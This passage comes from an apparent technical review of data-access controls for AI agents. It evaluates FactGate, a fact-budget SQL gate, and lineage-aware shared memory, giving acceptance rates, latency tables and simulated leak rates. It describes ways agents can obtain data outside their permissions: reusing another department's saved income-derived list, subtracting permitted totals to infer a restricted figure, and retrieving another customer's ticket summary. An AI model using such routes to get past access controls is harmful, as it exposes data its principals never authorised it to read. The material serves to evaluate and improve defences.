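FactGate must determine exactly which facts a query uses, so it accepts only a limited part of SQL. Wu had a language model write queries for 40 questions not used in FactGate's design, and FactGate accepted 22 of them (55%). The other 18 used features such as OR, division, subqueries or outer joins, which keep rows that have no match in the other table. Wu attributes 11 of these failures to features that the existing rules could support with more programming, and six to features that need new rules.

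FactGate accepted 55% of the queries, but Wu did not check whether they answered the questions. On a set of 40 that Wu had used to improve the system, it accepted 70%. An agent could rewrite some refused queries in a simpler form, but FactGate becomes less useful as the agent's reports become more complex. It accepted none of the 22 TPC-H queries.

Counting the facts also takes time. In Wu's main tests, a new query took 21.8 to 144 times as long through FactGate as directly on PostgreSQL. The table shows median times for four of the 16 workloads.

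| Rows returned | Values released | Base facts used | Direct | Through FactGate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 0.9 ms | 130 ms | 144 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.9 ms | 101 ms | 34.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,200,000 | 30 ms | 2,459 ms | 80.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,700,000 | 174 ms | 3,797 ms | 21.8 |

The largest ratio belongs to one of the fastest queries. In an agent, 130 milliseconds would hardly matter, because the language model usually takes longer than that to write the query. Eleven of the 16 workloads finished in under half a second. The two slowest each used more than a million base facts, although one returned only three rows. Repeating a query does not use up any of the budgets, but it is still usually slower than running the query directly.

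The frozen copies are a bigger problem for the support agent. A task keeps using the copy it started with, so the agent would not see a ticket that arrived after the company made that copy. FactGate is better suited to tasks such as monthly sales analysis, where yesterday's data is good enough.

Preparing a copy takes about 620 bytes and 23 microseconds per fact. The support database has 282,000 cells and 50,500 rows, so copying it would take roughly 200 megabytes and 8 seconds. A billion facts would take hundreds of gigabytes and several hours. Wu considers the system suitable for tables of about 100,000 to a million rows.

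All the measurements come from one laptop. Wu checked FactGate's counts against a separate program and found no disagreements, but Wu also wrote that program from the same specification. If the specification omits a way that a query uses data, both programs would miss it. An independent implementation would be a better test.

### Results that stay in an agent's memory

Agents often save results so that they or other agents can reuse them. A saved result can outlast the session that produced it, and once it is outside the database, row rules and column grants no longer apply to it.

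*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* gives the example of a company whose finance and marketing agents share a memory. The finance agent uses customers' incomes to compile a list of 12,400 high-value customers and saves it in that memory. The list looks harmless because it contains no incomes. When the marketing agent asks for high-value customers, the memory returns the list, although marketing has no right to use income data and could not have produced the list itself.

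The proposed solution stores each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. The memory returns a saved result only if the requesting department may read every sensitive column in that record. Otherwise it looks for an older result that the department may use, and if none exists, the agent runs a new query within its own permissions. In the example, the marketing agent would have to identify high-value customers from order data.

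The paper tests this in a simulation with three departments. A memory that ignored lineage had a leak rate of 18.8% with a simple database and 25.5% with the more complex TPC-H database. These rates depend on the requests the simulation generated, so they don't predict what a real company would see. With complete lineage there were no leaks, which follows from the rule itself. The more informative result is that reuse of saved results fell from about 96% of requests to 82%, so agents had to run roughly 13 or 14 more queries per 100 requests.

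An incomplete lineage record weakens the protection. When the record included only half of the columns used, the leak rate was 16.3% for the simple database and 10.3% for TPC-H. Leaks stopped only when the record was at least 75% complete for the simple database and 90% for TPC-H.

A parser that reads column names from the SQL, like the one in the paper's small trial, can miss columns that a view uses. A view called `customer_summary` might use income data even though its name does not show this. The paper recommends treating a result as fully sensitive if the parser fails, and claims that this limits the harm to unnecessary refusals. This rule does not seem to cover views, because a parser can accept `customer_summary` as an ordinary table without reporting a failure.

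An agent can also combine saved results. Like a query checker, the memory checks each request separately, so an agent could subtract one permitted total from another to work out a figure it isn't allowed to read. If someone has stored a risk score based on income as its own column, the lineage may name only the score and omit income.

For the support database, the most serious gap is that the rule checks columns but not rows. Suppose an agent saves its summary of customer 4812's tickets, and another agent later looks for background on a similar fault reported by customer 5001. Both agents are allowed to read the same columns, so the memory would return customer 4812's summary, even if each agent's database session covered only one customer. The company could prevent this by storing the customer number with each result and checking it before reuse. It could also give each task its own memory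 and delete it when the task ends, though agents would then have to repeat some queries.
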